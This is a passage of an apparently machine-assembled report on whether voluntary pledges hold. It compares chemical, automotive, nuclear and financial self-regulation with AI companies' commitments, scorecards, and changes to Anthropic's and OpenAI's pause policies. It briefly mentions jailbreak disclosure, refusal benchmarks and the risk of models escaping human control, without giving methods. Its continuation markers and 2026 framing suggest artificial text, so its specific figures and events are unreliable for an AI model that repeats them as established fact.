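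But the programme measured the fall from 1988, three years before it existed. GAO's *More Reliable Source Reduction Data Needed*, a 1994 report by Congress's auditors, objected that much of the reduction came before the programme or from companies that never joined. Economists then disagreed about whether the programme caused the rest. According to Innes and Sam, a 1999 study credited it with significant reductions. Vidovic and Khanna (2007), in *Can voluntary pollution prevention programs fulfill their promises?*, argued that the effect disappeared once they allowed for a downward trend unrelated to the programme.

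Later studies compared individual plants, and their results seem to depend on which plants they compared. Vidovic and Khanna (2011), in *Is Voluntary Pollution Abatement in the Absence of a Carrot or Stick Effective?*, looked at 2,034 plants owned by 197 companies that had all joined the programme. Some plants had also made commitments of their own, but these did no better than the others. Because every parent company had joined, the result can't simply reflect a difference between companies that join and companies that don't. But if a company cleaned up all its plants because of the programme, the comparison would miss that.

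*Reassessment of the Impact of the EPA's Voluntary 33/50 Program* (Bi and Khanna, 2012) also used plant-level participation, but its sample included plants whose companies had stayed out of the programme. It found that participants cut releases significantly faster. *Inducing pollution prevention adoption* (2017) found that participating plants were 38% more likely to adopt pollution-prevention practices. The weakness is again self-selection, since plants that already plan to cut releases have good reason to volunteer, and statistical corrections for this are imperfect.

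The programme probably caused some of the fall, but much less than the 50% that the EPA announced. The effect of an AI pledge can be overstated in the same way whenever the pledge covers something companies already do. OpenAI, for example, was already publishing model reports when it promised to do so.

### The carmakers' promise and the law that replaced it

In 1998 the European carmakers' association promised the European Commission that its members would cut the average carbon dioxide emissions of their new cars from about 186 grams per kilometre in 1995 to 140 by 2008. The promise was collective, so no manufacturer had its own quota, and the only sanction was the prospect of a law. In 2008 new cars sold in the European Union still averaged about 154 grams.

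The Union passed the law in 2009. It set an average of 130 grams for 2015, gave each manufacturer its own target and imposed fines that rose with each gram over it. The industry met the 130-gram target two years early and averaged about 120 grams in 2015. Official emissions fell by about 3.5% a year from 2008 to 2015, compared with about 1.4% a year from 1995 to 2008.

This is a before-and-after comparison without a control group, and fuel prices, car taxes and a recession also affected what people bought. The official figures also overstate the law's effect. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group, estimated that cars' real fuel use exceeded the laboratory figure by about 9% in 2001 and 42% in 2015. Manufacturers had become much better at passing the test. The fines got companies to meet the target, but much of the improvement in test results did not occur in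 real driving. A binding law on AI testing could fail in the same way if developers learned to train models for the test.

### A statement that few boards approved

In August 2019, the heads of 181 large American companies signed a statement by the Business Roundtable, a lobby group for chief executives. They committed themselves to serving customers, workers, suppliers and communities as well as shareholders. For *The Illusory Promise of Stakeholder Governance* (2020), Lucian Bebchuk and Roberto Tallarita of Harvard Law School contacted the companies to find out who had approved the decision to sign. Of the 48 that answered, only one said its board of directors had. Boards normally approve major changes of direction, so Bebchuk and Tallarita concluded that the chief executives did not expect to change much.

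*Will Corporations Deliver Value to All Stakeholders?* (2022) examined the governance documents of more than a hundred companies that had signed the Business Roundtable's 2019 pledge to serve all stakeholders. Most kept wording that put shareholders first, including companies that revised their guidelines after signing. The evidence is limited because most companies never answered when asked whether their boards had approved the pledge, the study had no comparison group, and a firm could treat its workers better without rewriting any document.

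Aneesh Raghunandan and Shivaram Rajgopal's *Do Socially Responsible Firms Walk the Talk?* compared signatories with other firms in the same industries. The signatories had broken environmental and labour laws more often and spent more on lobbying. This is mainly evidence of which firms sign, and weaker evidence of what signing changes, but it fits the pattern in Responsible Care, where the dirtier firms joined. It is also easy to check whether an AI company's board approved a pledge.

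### Pledging one thing and lobbying for another

The best-documented gap between promises and lobbying is in climate policy. InfluenceMap, a think tank that grades companies' political activity, examined nearly 300 of the world's largest companies in 2023. It judged 58% to be at risk of "net zero greenwash" because their lobbying did not support the climate goals they had announced. The figure depends on how InfluenceMap grades public statements and records, and on how much support for policy it expects from a company with such a goal. It shows a mismatch, but not whether the pledges affected the lobbying.

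BP's record on carbon pricing shows how hard it is to infer a company's motives. BP said it favoured a price on carbon, but in 2018 it gave about $13 million to defeat a ballot measure that would have imposed one in Washington State. It objected that the measure exempted some large polluters. The objection was probably at least partly sincere, since BP backed the cap-and-trade law that the state passed in 2021. It had looked like an excuse, though, and the state went without a carbon price in the meantime.

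ExxonMobil also publicly supported a carbon tax. In 2021 Greenpeace UK's investigative unit released a secretly filmed interview in which an ExxonMobil lobbyist said he did not expect such a tax to pass and that supporting it gave the company a talking point. ExxonMobil's chief executive disowned the remarks. Whatever ExxonMobil's real view, a company risks little by endorsing a law that has no chance of passing, so an AI company's support for regulation is much more credible when a particular bill might pass.

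The amount a company spends on lobbying is less informative than what it lobbies for. Magali Delmas, Jinghui Lim and Nicholas Nairn-Birch found in *Corporate Environmental Performance and Lobbying* (2016) that the highest and the lowest emitters both lobbied more than firms in the middle. Some clean firms presumably wanted rules that would hurt their dirtier rivals.

### Nuclear operators and stockbrokers

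The most admired case of self-regulation is the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which American nuclear operators founded in 1979 after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island. Its teams inspect and grade each plant, and the chief executives learn one another's grades. The political scientist Joseph Rees, whose 1994 book King and Lenox cite, concluded that INPO had greatly reduced the risk of accidents. Every US operator joined, so this case also has no control group, and the government was tightening its own rules at the same time, which may also have reduced the risk.

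Unlike Responsible Care, INPO also has help from a regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses reactors. Rees called the Commission a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". According to King and Lenox, INPO twice passed its own assessment of a plant to the Commission, which in one case ordered a shutdown. An operator that ignores INPO therefore risks a shutdown as well as embarrassment in front of its peers.

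An accident at one plant also harms the other operators. As INPO's founding chairman put it, "Each licensee is a hostage of each other licensee". The harm is partly to their reputation and partly financial. Under the Price-Anderson Act, if damage from an accident exceeds the plant's own insurance, every operator has to contribute, with a maximum of more than $100 million per reactor. Finally, there were few operators, and regulation limited the competition between them, so they could share safety lessons without losing customers.

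Stockbrokers are the other standard example, and a proposed AI standards body is modelled on their regulator, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). FINRA is a private organisation that writes rules, inspects firms, fines them and can bar people from the trade. But little about it is voluntary. Nearly all brokers who deal with the American public must belong, and a federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), must approve most of its rules and can overturn its punishments.

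That supervision has mattered. In 1996 the SEC censured FINRA's predecessor for failing to police dealers who were keeping their trading margins artificially wide, and made it reduce the dealers' influence over enforcement. FINRA's record is mixed. *The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct* (Egan, Matvos and Seru, 2019) found that about 7% of financial advisers had a record of misconduct. About half of those caught lost their jobs, but 44% of those who did found another in the industry within a year. Since nearly every broker has to join, nobody can say how much worse misconduct would be without FINRA.

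### When inspectors help and threats do not

INPO and FINRA suggest that self-regulation needs a strong regulator behind it, but they are only two cases. In *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, Short and Toffel (2010) tested the idea on a sample of US industrial facilities that were subject to the Clean Air Act and had committed to self-regulation, using data from 1993 to 2003. Facilities were more likely to follow through when regulators closely monitored both them and their competitors, and less likely when they had committed under an explicit threat of sanctions. Those with poor compliance records were also significantly less likely to follow through.

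The finding about threats is surprising, because a threat should give a firm more reason to comply. Short and Toffel's explanation is that regulators can strengthen or undermine a firm's own sense that it ought to comply. A firm in trouble may also promise reform mainly to placate the regulator, as in the models of firms that volunteer just enough to avoid a law. The study can't fully separate these explanations, since regulators don't threaten facilities at random. Either way, a promise made under a specific threat deserves less trust than the same promise from a company that only expects regular inspections.

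### Which of these conditions hold for AI

| Condition | Nuclear operators | Stockbrokers | Chemical firms before 2005 | AI developers in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A regulator can act when self-regulation fails | Yes, it can close a plant | Yes, it can end a firm's right to trade | Only where a firm also breaks the law | Not in general; no US agency licenses frontier models |
| Outsiders can measure results | Yes, through inspections | Partly, through trading records and complaints | Yes, for toxic releases | Only partly |
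| Members suffer for one another's failures | Yes, in reputation and money | Somewhat | Yes, especially after Bhopal | Probably |
| Members can cooperate without losing business | Mostly | No, but joining is compulsory | Only partly | Rarely |

AI developers most resemble the nuclear operators in being few and conspicuous. Six companies signed the 2026 accord, few enough for each to notice what the others do. A disaster at one would probably hurt the others too, since it could bring strict laws on all of them. Even fierce competitors can be hurt by each other's failures. Barnett and King cite a study in which General Motors lost more from a Ford or Chrysler recall than the recalling company did.

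Companies whose fortunes depend on one another have a reason to set up a common body, but each is still tempted to leave the effort to the others, as Lenox (2004) points out in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*. Nuclear operators overcame this temptation with the backing of a regulator and little competition for customers, two advantages that AI developers lack.

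Measurement is the other large gap. King and Lenox could test Responsible Care only because a law made every sizeable plant report the same chemicals every year. There is no equivalent record of what each AI model can do and how its safeguards perform. The 2026 accord requires companies to set up outside evaluation, but experience with chemical audits suggests this will help only if evaluators test the models themselves and compare results across companies.

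Anyone can apply the finding about poor compliers to AI without waiting for a regulator. If it holds there, a developer that has missed earlier commitments is unlikely to keep the next one, however strongly worded.

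## Scorecards of what companies did after pledging

Several groups have compared what AI companies promised with what they did and published the results as scores or grades. Nearly all of these scorecards rely on what the companies disclose about themselves, so a company that kept a promise without saying so can score as badly as one that broke it.

### From a promise to a score

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) is the most thorough scorecard of the 2023 White House commitments. Four researchers at Brown, Harvard and Stanford scored all 16 signatories on all eight promises, using 30 yes-or-no indicators per company. They counted only what the companies themselves had published by 31 December 2024. When an indicator concerned a particular model, they looked at the company's flagship, such as OpenAI's o1.

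The fourth commitment shows how this worked. Companies promised to set up "bounty systems, contests, or prizes" for people who report weaknesses such as unsafe behaviour, "or to include AI systems in their existing bug bounty programs". (A bug bounty is a payment to an outsider who reports a flaw in a company's software.) Wang and colleagues turned each half of this promise into an indicator. To meet the first, a company needed a scheme that covered its flagship model, rewarded reports of safety problems, was open to outsiders and had public instructions for taking part. A general company-wide bounty didn't count. To meet the second, it had to extend an existing bounty to AI systems.

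The researchers then searched each company's papers, policies and web pages, and used an AI search tool to find documents they had missed. Adobe got one point out of two because its existing bounty covered Firefly, its image generator, but it had no separate scheme. Salesforce got none because it never specified that its bounty covered AI, though it had cited the bounty as proof that it was keeping the promise. Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI got both points, eight companies got neither, and the average was 34%.

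That average is too harsh, because companies promised either to set up a new bounty scheme or to extend an existing one. Adobe, Amazon, Google and Meta fully kept the promise by extending their existing schemes, and Inflection did so by setting up a new one. If a company gets full marks for doing either, the average rises to 50%. This adds only about one percentage point to the average across all 30 indicators, but without the correction, Adobe's score of 50% could be misread as a half-broken promise.

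Two of the researchers scored every indicator separately and agreed on 363 of the 480 answers, or 76%. Random yes-or-no answers would match about half the time. Because the two scorers initially disagreed on about seven of each company's 30 indicators, a gap of one or two indicators between companies means very little. They settled the disagreements in discussion with their co-authors.

Vague promises caused much of the disagreement, and Wang and colleagues scored these leniently. They gave credit for a constructive step even if the company also did something that worked against it. Meta, for example, got the point for protecting children because it works with two child-safety organisations, although the researchers note that encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

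### How the 16 companies scored

Companies scored 53.3% on average, or 256 of 480 possible points. This final figure comes from the results section of the published paper by Wang and colleagues and matches the full table of scores. The abstract gives 52% on the journal's website and 54% in the paper itself. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80%, Google with 77% and Microsoft with 73%. Apple came last with 13%, though it had signed only five months before the cut-off.

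| White House commitment | Indicators | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Marking AI-made sound and pictures | 4 | 92% |
| Public reports on new models | 7 | 64% |
| Research on harms to society | 4 | 55% |
| Sharing information about dangers | 4 | 53% |
| Red-teaming | 3 | 35% |
| Helping with society's greatest challenges | 3 | 35% |
| Rewards for outsiders who report weaknesses | 2 | 34% |
| Security of model weights | 3 | 17% |

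Eleven of the 16 companies scored zero on the security of model weights. (The results section gives an average of 23%, apparently because the table of scores gives Palantir full marks while the text lists it among the zeros.) Companies that scored zero may still protect their weights, because the scores depend on what companies publish. Wang and colleagues accept that companies have reason to withhold some details that could help a thief. But for each of the three indicators, at least one company had published enough to get the point, so the others could probably disclose more without much danger. Meta's zero is also hard to interpret because the researchers scored it on Llama 3.3, a model whose weights anyone can download, so the promise mattered only until the release.

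By contrast, the 92% average for marking AI content is too high. Only eight of the companies had models that make sound or pictures, and the researchers gave the others full marks by default. Anthropic received four points this way, and without those four indicators its score would be 77%. The eight companies to which the promise applied averaged 84%, still the best result on any commitment.

The White House text says that companies have "different responsibilities depending on their roles", but it gives them all the same list of promises. Wang and colleagues think this was a mistake and recommend tailoring promises to what each company does. Their own scoring has a related problem. A company got full credit for the marking promise if the promise didn't apply to it, but one that mostly doesn't build models could still get zero for not describing how it protects model weights.

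The 64% for public reports is probably the most useful number in the study, because the companies had promised to publish this information. All 16 described what their models can do, which also helps them advertise. Only five, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, had published safety evaluations for severe risks such as weapons. A company could miss that point without breaking its promise, because the commitment exempts dangerous findings and less powerful models. Still, it's hard to believe that those exemptions explain why all eleven other companies missed it.

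The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, and the eight that signed that September averaged 45%. Wang and colleagues doubt that the two extra months explain the gap, and suspect that the commitments fitted the first group's business better. Six of the seven early signatories also belonged to the Frontier Model Forum, the industry's safety body, and averaged 74%. Inflection, the only early signatory outside it, scored 37%, which is below the later group's average, so signing early probably doesn't explain the higher scores.

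Membership of the Forum earned companies up to two points on information sharing, which explains only a small part of the gap. Size alone doesn't explain the rest, because Apple, IBM and Nvidia are far bigger than Anthropic and scored much lower. It seems more likely that frontier companies already wrote long technical reports on their models, which gave the scorers plenty of material.

### Sending the companies a test report

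In February 2024 a researcher working in a personal capacity looked up how 15 of the White House signatories accepted reports of weaknesses, sent them test reports, and graded their handling out of 20. Google and Nvidia got 20. Microsoft got 18, as did Google DeepMind, which the researcher graded separately from Google. Amazon and Adobe got 6, and Stability AI got 1. The average was about 11.

A company that only listed an email address and answered its messages would have scored 17 and ranked fifth. Press offices were much easier to reach, and the researcher found an email address for every one within minutes. Companies also handled ordinary security flaws better than flaws in a model's behaviour, such as a way to bypass its safeguards.

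These results look quite different from the bounty scores. Nvidia got 20 out of 20 in the test but neither of the two bounty points from Wang and colleagues, while OpenAI and Anthropic got both bounty points but only 12 and 13 out of 20 in the test. Timing explains part of the difference, since Wang and colleagues counted everything up to the end of 2024 and Anthropic expanded its bounty that year. The two exercises also had different subjects, and a company can pay generously for reports but answer them slowly, or answer promptly without paying.

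If the aim is for outsiders to report dangers and for companies to act on them, a test message is better evidence than a policy page. The evidence is still limited, because one person sent the reports at one point in time, and a prompt reply doesn't mean anyone fixed the flaw. The scores also covered a pledge to the British government about reporting channels, and Nvidia and several other companies had not made that pledge.

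Later accounts suggest that the problem persisted. About a year after the White House pledge, the Federation of American Scientists judged that few signatories had kept the promise on outside reporting, and noted that leading companies' terms of service prohibited safety research on their products. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, Gleave reports that developers listen to FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for many of them before release, but dispute how serious a flaw is, set their own timetable for fixing it and don't guarantee to act on it. Gleave and the Federation both want companies to change their rules, so they have some reason to stress the failures, but anybody can check the complaint about terms of service.

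A yes-or-no score also hides the difference between policies that exclude AI flaws and policies that never mention them. *Abuse risks are often inherent to product features* (2026), a study of 264 AI vendors, separates the two. A researcher who finds an AI flaw knows that the first kind of policy doesn't cover it, but with the second kind they have to guess whether a report would be welcome or would get them banned.

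### What the Munich signatories reported

The companies that signed the 2024 Munich accord on elections had promised "transparency to the public", which makes silence more damaging. For the Brennan Center's *Tech Companies Pledged to Protect Elections from AI* (2025), researchers at this legal institute at New York University reviewed what the 27 signatories had reported about their eight commitments. The companies had three chances to report:

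- In May 2024, Senator Mark Warner, then chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, wrote to ask what they had done. About 85% gave him some information.
- The accord's website published progress updates in September 2024. Fewer than half of the companies supplied one.
- In December 2024 the Brennan Center asked all 27 for more information, and twelve replied.

Only six companies used all three: ElevenLabs, Google, LG AI Research, Microsoft, OpenAI and TikTok. The Brennan Center may have received fewer replies because it wrote over the Christmas holidays. In an email dated 18 December, it asked Amazon for a statement before 16 January. But the timing can't explain the poor response on the accord's own website. Companies seem to have put more effort into answering a senator, who could help write a law, than into informing the public, which had little power over them.

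The Brennan Center rated each commitment as met, partly met, or not reported, using each company's best answer from the three occasions. It accepted every claim without checking it. It left out commitments that didn't apply to a company. For example, it didn't expect Arm, which designs processors, to have a policy on deceptive content, which is fairer than giving Arm full credit or none.

Even by this generous method, companies on average addressed only about 66% of the commitments across the three occasions. Many answers were also too vague to assess. The social media platform X told Warner that its "safety teams remain alert" to manipulation, but described nothing they had done. Google, by contrast, listed specific projects, including a €25 million contribution to a fund for fact-checkers.

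The Brennan Center could not go further because the accord gave outsiders no right to audit anything and set no common measures of progress. It recommends that signatories of any future accord pay into a common fund for independent audits. It also points out that there is no direct evidence that AI-made disinformation changed the result of a major election in 2024. This doesn't show that the companies kept their promises, since the danger may have been smaller than people feared.

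### The AI Safety Index of July 2026

The main source for more recent evidence is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), whose July edition was still the latest at the start of December. It grades nine companies on their safety practices in general, so promises are only part of what it assesses. Its 37 indicators cover six areas: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety (preparation for AI that could escape human control), governance, and information sharing.

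The institute's staff collected evidence up to 3 June 2026 from public documents, news reports, test results and a 35-question survey of the companies. Seven reviewers then gave the companies letter grades, each in the areas they knew best. Six are academics: David Krueger, Sharon Li, Tegan Maharaj, Stuart Russell, Robert Trager and Yi Zeng. The seventh, Sneha Revanur, founded the campaign group Encode. The reviewers decided how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged their grades within each area, then averaged the results across areas. It doesn't publish the individual grades, so outsiders can't see how much the reviewers disagreed.

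The next table compares the results with those in the previous December's edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025). Scores use the American grading scale, from 0 for an F to 4 for an A.

| Company | December 2025 | July 2026 | Answered the 2026 survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.67) | C+ (2.66) | Yes |
| OpenAI | C+ (2.31) | C (2.28) | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.08) | C (2.01) | Yes |
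| Meta | D (1.10) | D+ (1.32) | Yes |
| Z.ai | D (1.12) | D- (0.88) | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- (0.98) | D- (0.87) | No |
| xAI | D (1.17) | F (0.65) | No |
| DeepSeek | D (1.02) | F (0.47) | No |
| Mistral | Not graded | F (0.33) | No |

OpenAI's letter grade dropped because its score fell by 0.03 points, which is surely too little to be meaningful. xAI's and DeepSeek's scores fell much more.

In its most important finding about promises, the institute reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause unilaterally if a model approached certain danger thresholds. In some cases, pausing now depends on what competitors do. One reviewer wrote that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board".

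The grades barely reflect this. Anthropic's overall score fell by 0.01, and its grade for safety frameworks rose from C+ to B-. A plausible reason for the rise is that reviewers found Anthropic's framework the most detailed of the nine companies', and detail counts for a lot in that area. But a company can evidently withdraw one of its most important promises and get a better grade for the document that contained it. The reviewers' comments are therefore a better guide than the letter grades to whether companies keep their word.

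The index also gave some credit for signing promises. Mistral and Z.ai (then called Zhipu) both signed the Seoul commitments, which required a published safety framework by February 2025. According to the institute, neither had published one by June 2026, but signing such commitments slightly raised their grades for safety frameworks. One reviewer dismissed the signatures as generic. The disclosure problem mostly disappears for this promise, because outsiders can see whether a company has published a framework.

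### Who is doing the grading

The Future of Life Institute campaigns on AI risk as well as grading companies. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) describes it as a long-standing advocate of aggressive action against catastrophic AI risk, and notes that Russell, Krueger and Maharaj share significant concerns about advanced AI. When the index came out, the institute's chair, Max Tegmark, said that AI companies were "sprinting toward a cliff".

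This outlook affects what the index measures. One of the six areas is existential safety, where no company scored above a D+. One indicator records whether a company endorsed an October 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and controllable. Another records whether the company answered the institute's own survey. A company could reasonably disagree with the statement or decline the survey without breaking any promise. But these are only two of the 37 indicators, and a reader who distrusts the panel can check most of the evidence, which the institute publishes with the grades.

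Mistral told Axios that the method penalises open models like its own, because the businesses that download them add their own safety controls. This objection is fair for some indicators, such as those on preventing users from removing safeguards, but it doesn't explain why Mistral has no published safety framework.

The survey is a more serious problem, because all five companies that answered it rank above all four that didn't. Careful companies may be more willing to answer, but answering also gives reviewers more to credit, and the survey asked about matters on which companies publish little, such as whistleblower protection. xAI fell from fourth place to seventh in this edition, the first since the original for which it sent no answers. The missing survey probably isn't the whole reason, since reviewers also cited reports that people had used xAI's chatbot, Grok, to make sexual images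 of children.

The institute acknowledges that companies control what they disclose, that it can't always tell poor transparency from poor practice, and that it has to assume official reports are truthful. It doesn't grade the security of model weights because companies rarely disclose enough to judge it, which seems wiser than recording eleven scores of zero.

### Is it fair to score disclosures?

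Wang and colleagues concede that only the sixth of the eight White House commitments includes a promise to publish information. They give several reasons for scoring the other seven on public evidence too. The promises were public and prominent, and companies had spoken in favour of transparency. One stated aim of the commitments was to earn public trust, which is hard to do without showing results. Scoring only a company's own documents also treats companies equally, because each can raise its score by publishing more.

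This is a good reason to use the scores to decide how far to believe a company, since reputation does little to keep a secretive company honest, but a weaker reason to use them to decide who broke a promise. For example, Adobe tested Firefly internally for dangers but got no point for internal red-teaming because its documents didn't make clear which risks the tests covered.

Published scores may also change what companies do. The Future of Life Institute hopes its grades will put reputational pressure on companies, and Tegmark told Axios that the survey was already influencing internal discussions. But the pressure may improve companies' documents more than their safety practices. Companies can see from a scorecard exactly which documents earn points, and they may produce those and do nothing more, like the vendor in Burnat and Davidson's model.

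Testing the models themselves partly avoids this problem. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (1 December 2026) introduces an index that measures how reliably models refuse harmful requests, including when users try common tricks to get round the refusal, while still answering harmless ones. A company can't raise its score by publishing a policy, although it could train a model to do well on the public parts of the test. But such an index covers only a small part of what companies promised. For example, testing a model's answers can't show whether the company protects the model's weights or listens to its safety staff.

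### What companies might have done anyway

None of these scorecards measures what the promises changed. Wang and colleagues searched for anything the companies had done since the start of 2023, more than six months before the first of them signed. Some of the evidence is older. Salesforce got the point for protecting children because of its role in a task force against child abuse imagery, based on a 2019 source. Wang and colleagues attribute the perfect score for describing what models can do to market forces.

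Comparing signatories with other companies doesn't solve the problem either. The four companies in the July 2026 index that had made the White House promises ranked above the five that had not. But the White House approached leading American developers, some of which already had large safety teams, and Chinese companies publish under different rules. Unlike in the chemical industry, the more careful companies may have been the ones that joined, which would make the pledge look more effective than it was.

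Wang and colleagues recommend that companies report, six months after making a promise, what they have done about it and whether they would have done it anyway. A company's own answer to the second question would be hard to trust, and the dates when its practices began would be more useful. The researchers have published the evidence behind all 480 scores, so somebody could use it to separate practices that began before a company signed from those that began afterwards, and then look for the same practices at developers that never signed.

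## Company promises that were kept, rewritten or missed

A total score doesn't show what happened to each promise. A few promises have a well-documented history, mostly because they made the news when a company broke its word, or gave something up and told people about it. A company that publishes a model report on time doesn't make headlines. These histories therefore show what can happen to a promise under pressure, but not how often companies keep their word.

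### A fifth of OpenAI's computing power

In July 2023, OpenAI promised a fifth of "the compute we've secured to date" to its "Superalignment" team, which was set up for a four-year effort to control AI systems smarter than people. The promise looked unusually serious because few AI pledges contain a number.

In May 2024 the team's two leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left OpenAI, and the company dissolved the team. Leike wrote that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". Days later, Fortune (2024) reported that OpenAI had never allocated the promised computing power, according to half a dozen people familiar with the team's work. These sources were anonymous, but Leike's public account is consistent with theirs, and OpenAI does not seem to have published any figures that contradict them.

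The promise was also less precise than it looked. "Secured" could cover only the chips OpenAI was already using, or also those it had on order. OpenAI could have meant to provide a fifth of that computing power throughout the four years, or a total that it could deliver mostly at the end. On the second reading, the company has until July 2027, but it's hard to believe that it planned to deliver most of the computing power late to a team it dissolved within a year.

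OpenAI's promise to give safety research a fifth of the computing power it had in mid-2023 would be fairly easy to keep by now. If a company's computing power tripled every year (an invented rate), that fifth would be less than 1% of what it had three years later. OpenAI may well use more than that for safety research today. But a fifth was a real sacrifice when OpenAI made the promise, and the company probably broke it. If OpenAI had published the total, a yearly schedule and the amount it actually used, people could have checked without relying on anonymous sources.

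### Late reports and missing frameworks

On 25 March 2025 Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, its most capable model at the time, and within days anyone could use it for free. Google didn't publish a model card, the document that describes a model's abilities and safety tests, until 16 April. It had promised the White House that it would publish reports on all significant new public releases, and promised transparency again in Seoul. Google said the March release was "experimental" and that documentation would come later.

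That August, in an open letter organised by the campaign group PauseAI, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking its Seoul commitments. Among other things, they wanted Google to treat a model as deployed once the public can use it. Google replied that it was fulfilling its commitments.

Google's position is defensible on the wording alone, because neither text sets a deadline for the report. But a model that millions of people can use is equally risky whether or not the company calls it experimental, and a report published three weeks after release can't help anyone decide whether to use the model in those weeks. Google's defence would have failed if the promise had required the report "on or before the day of release".

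The Seoul commitments set the Paris summit of 10 and 11 February 2025 as the deadline for publishing safety frameworks. About a dozen companies had published one by then, several of them in the last ten days, which suggests that the deadline had some effect. Elon Musk's company xAI published only a draft, which covered future models not yet in development. It promised a revised version within three months but took six. The Future of Life Institute found that Mistral and Z.ai still had not published a framework sixteen months after the deadline.

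A company that misses a deadline like this has clearly broken its promise. But the governments that collected the signatures imposed no penalty, and the embarrassment evidently didn't bother Mistral and Z.ai much.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, Anthropic (2023) committed to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever the models' abilities outgrew its safety procedures. It also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause. The policy sorted safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely modelled on the rules for laboratories that handle dangerous germs. Anthropic put its models of the time at ASL-2 and reserved ASL-3 for models that would substantially increase the risk of catastrophic misuse or that showed early signs of being able to copy themselves and operate alone.

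In a footnote, Anthropic ruled out using other companies' dangerous models as an excuse for its own. It allowed for substantially loosening the rules only in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state racing towards imminent catastrophe, and only after consulting governments. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, its response to the British government, Anthropic called the commitment to pause perhaps the "most notable aspect" of the policy.

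By May 2025, Anthropic had changed its position on rivals. In version 2.2 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), the company still promised to pause training if it couldn't protect a model well enough. But a footnote now allowed it to lower its safeguards if another developer passed a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic reasoned that its own models would then add little to the total risk. If it used this exception, it would have to acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to act.

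In February 2026, version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* removed the general promise to pause. The current version, 3.4 (2026), commits the company to delay in only two situations, both involving models that could automate AI research. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the risk of catastrophe, or until it loses its lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has good safeguards, it will delay until its own are at least as good.

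Neither situation covers what seems to be the most likely kind of race, in which several companies are close together and at least one is careless. Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases too, but it no longer promises to.

Anthropic (2026) gave three main reasons for the rewrite:

- Tests often couldn't establish whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so Anthropic could no longer argue that the risk was low. It also supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were ambiguous, and stronger models were available by the time such studies finished.
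- Governments had moved slowly, and US politics had turned towards competitiveness and growth.
- One company may be unable to meet the highest standards alone. Anthropic cited a report by the research organisation RAND which found that security against the most capable state hackers is "currently not possible".

Anthropic added that it could have made compliance easy by defining the higher levels loosely, but that this would have undermined the spirit of the policy. The company deserves some credit for this, since few people would have noticed if it had quietly weakened them. According to Firstpost, it also told the press that the change reflected "heightened competition".

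Critics objected less to Anthropic's new policy than to the change from the old one. A commenter in the online discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* recalled that Anthropic employees had talked about revising the policy as they learned more, but had never described it as conditional on what other companies did. The commenter argued that Anthropic could have written that condition down if it had been the plan. Holden Karnofsky, who had advocated the changes, thinks that specific commitments were a mistake and that ambitious goals work better. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz discusses this defence in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) and points out that Karnofsky wasn't at Anthropic when it made those commitments.

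Anthropic followed its amendment procedure when it dropped the substance of its promise in 2026. The procedure requires board approval after consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of outside trustees. But in 2023 Anthropic had told readers to expect mostly incremental updates, and had described only an extreme emergency as grounds for a substantial loosening. The 2026 change was a comprehensive rewrite, and there was no emergency. Anthropic itself writes that the situation it fears, in which it pauses while careless rivals press on, "has not yet arisen". People who relied on the original promise have good reason to feel misled.

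Anthropic has since adjusted the trigger for what remains. In April 2026 it clarified that AI would have to double the pace of AI progress as a whole, and that doubling researchers' productivity would not be enough. In July it added that the threshold would not be met if progress were steady or slowing, even if progress would have been dramatically slower without AI's help. Anthropic says these changes were attempts to express what it had always meant, which is plausible because the idea is hard to define. But both times it settled on a reading that makes the trigger come later.

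### OpenAI's framework

OpenAI's rules on stopping changed less. In December 2023, in the first version of its Preparedness Framework, it promised not to develop a model further if the risk remained "critical" after safeguards. The April 2025 version, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), uses "critical" for abilities that create an unprecedented kind of threat, such as, in hacking, the ability to find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. If a model reaches that level, OpenAI is to "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards that would be good enough, which it judges for itself.

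The 2025 version also introduced a clause on rivals. If another developer releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own, but only if:

- it has rigorously confirmed what the rival did;
- the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm;
- it announces the change publicly;
- its safeguards remain more protective than the rival's, and it shares information to prove this.

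These conditions are stricter than those in Anthropic's 2025 footnote, which didn't require the company to stay more protective than the careless rival. But if the worst developer has almost no safeguards, being more protective is a very low standard, and most of the restraint has to come from the condition about overall risk, which OpenAI assesses itself.

| Policy | When the company promises to stop | What it may do if a rival lacks safeguards |
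|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, September 2023 | Whenever a model outgrows its safety procedures | Loosen its rules only in an extreme emergency |
| Anthropic, May 2025 | When it can't protect a model to the required standard, even by interim means | Lower its safeguards, if it acknowledges the overall danger and argues for regulation |
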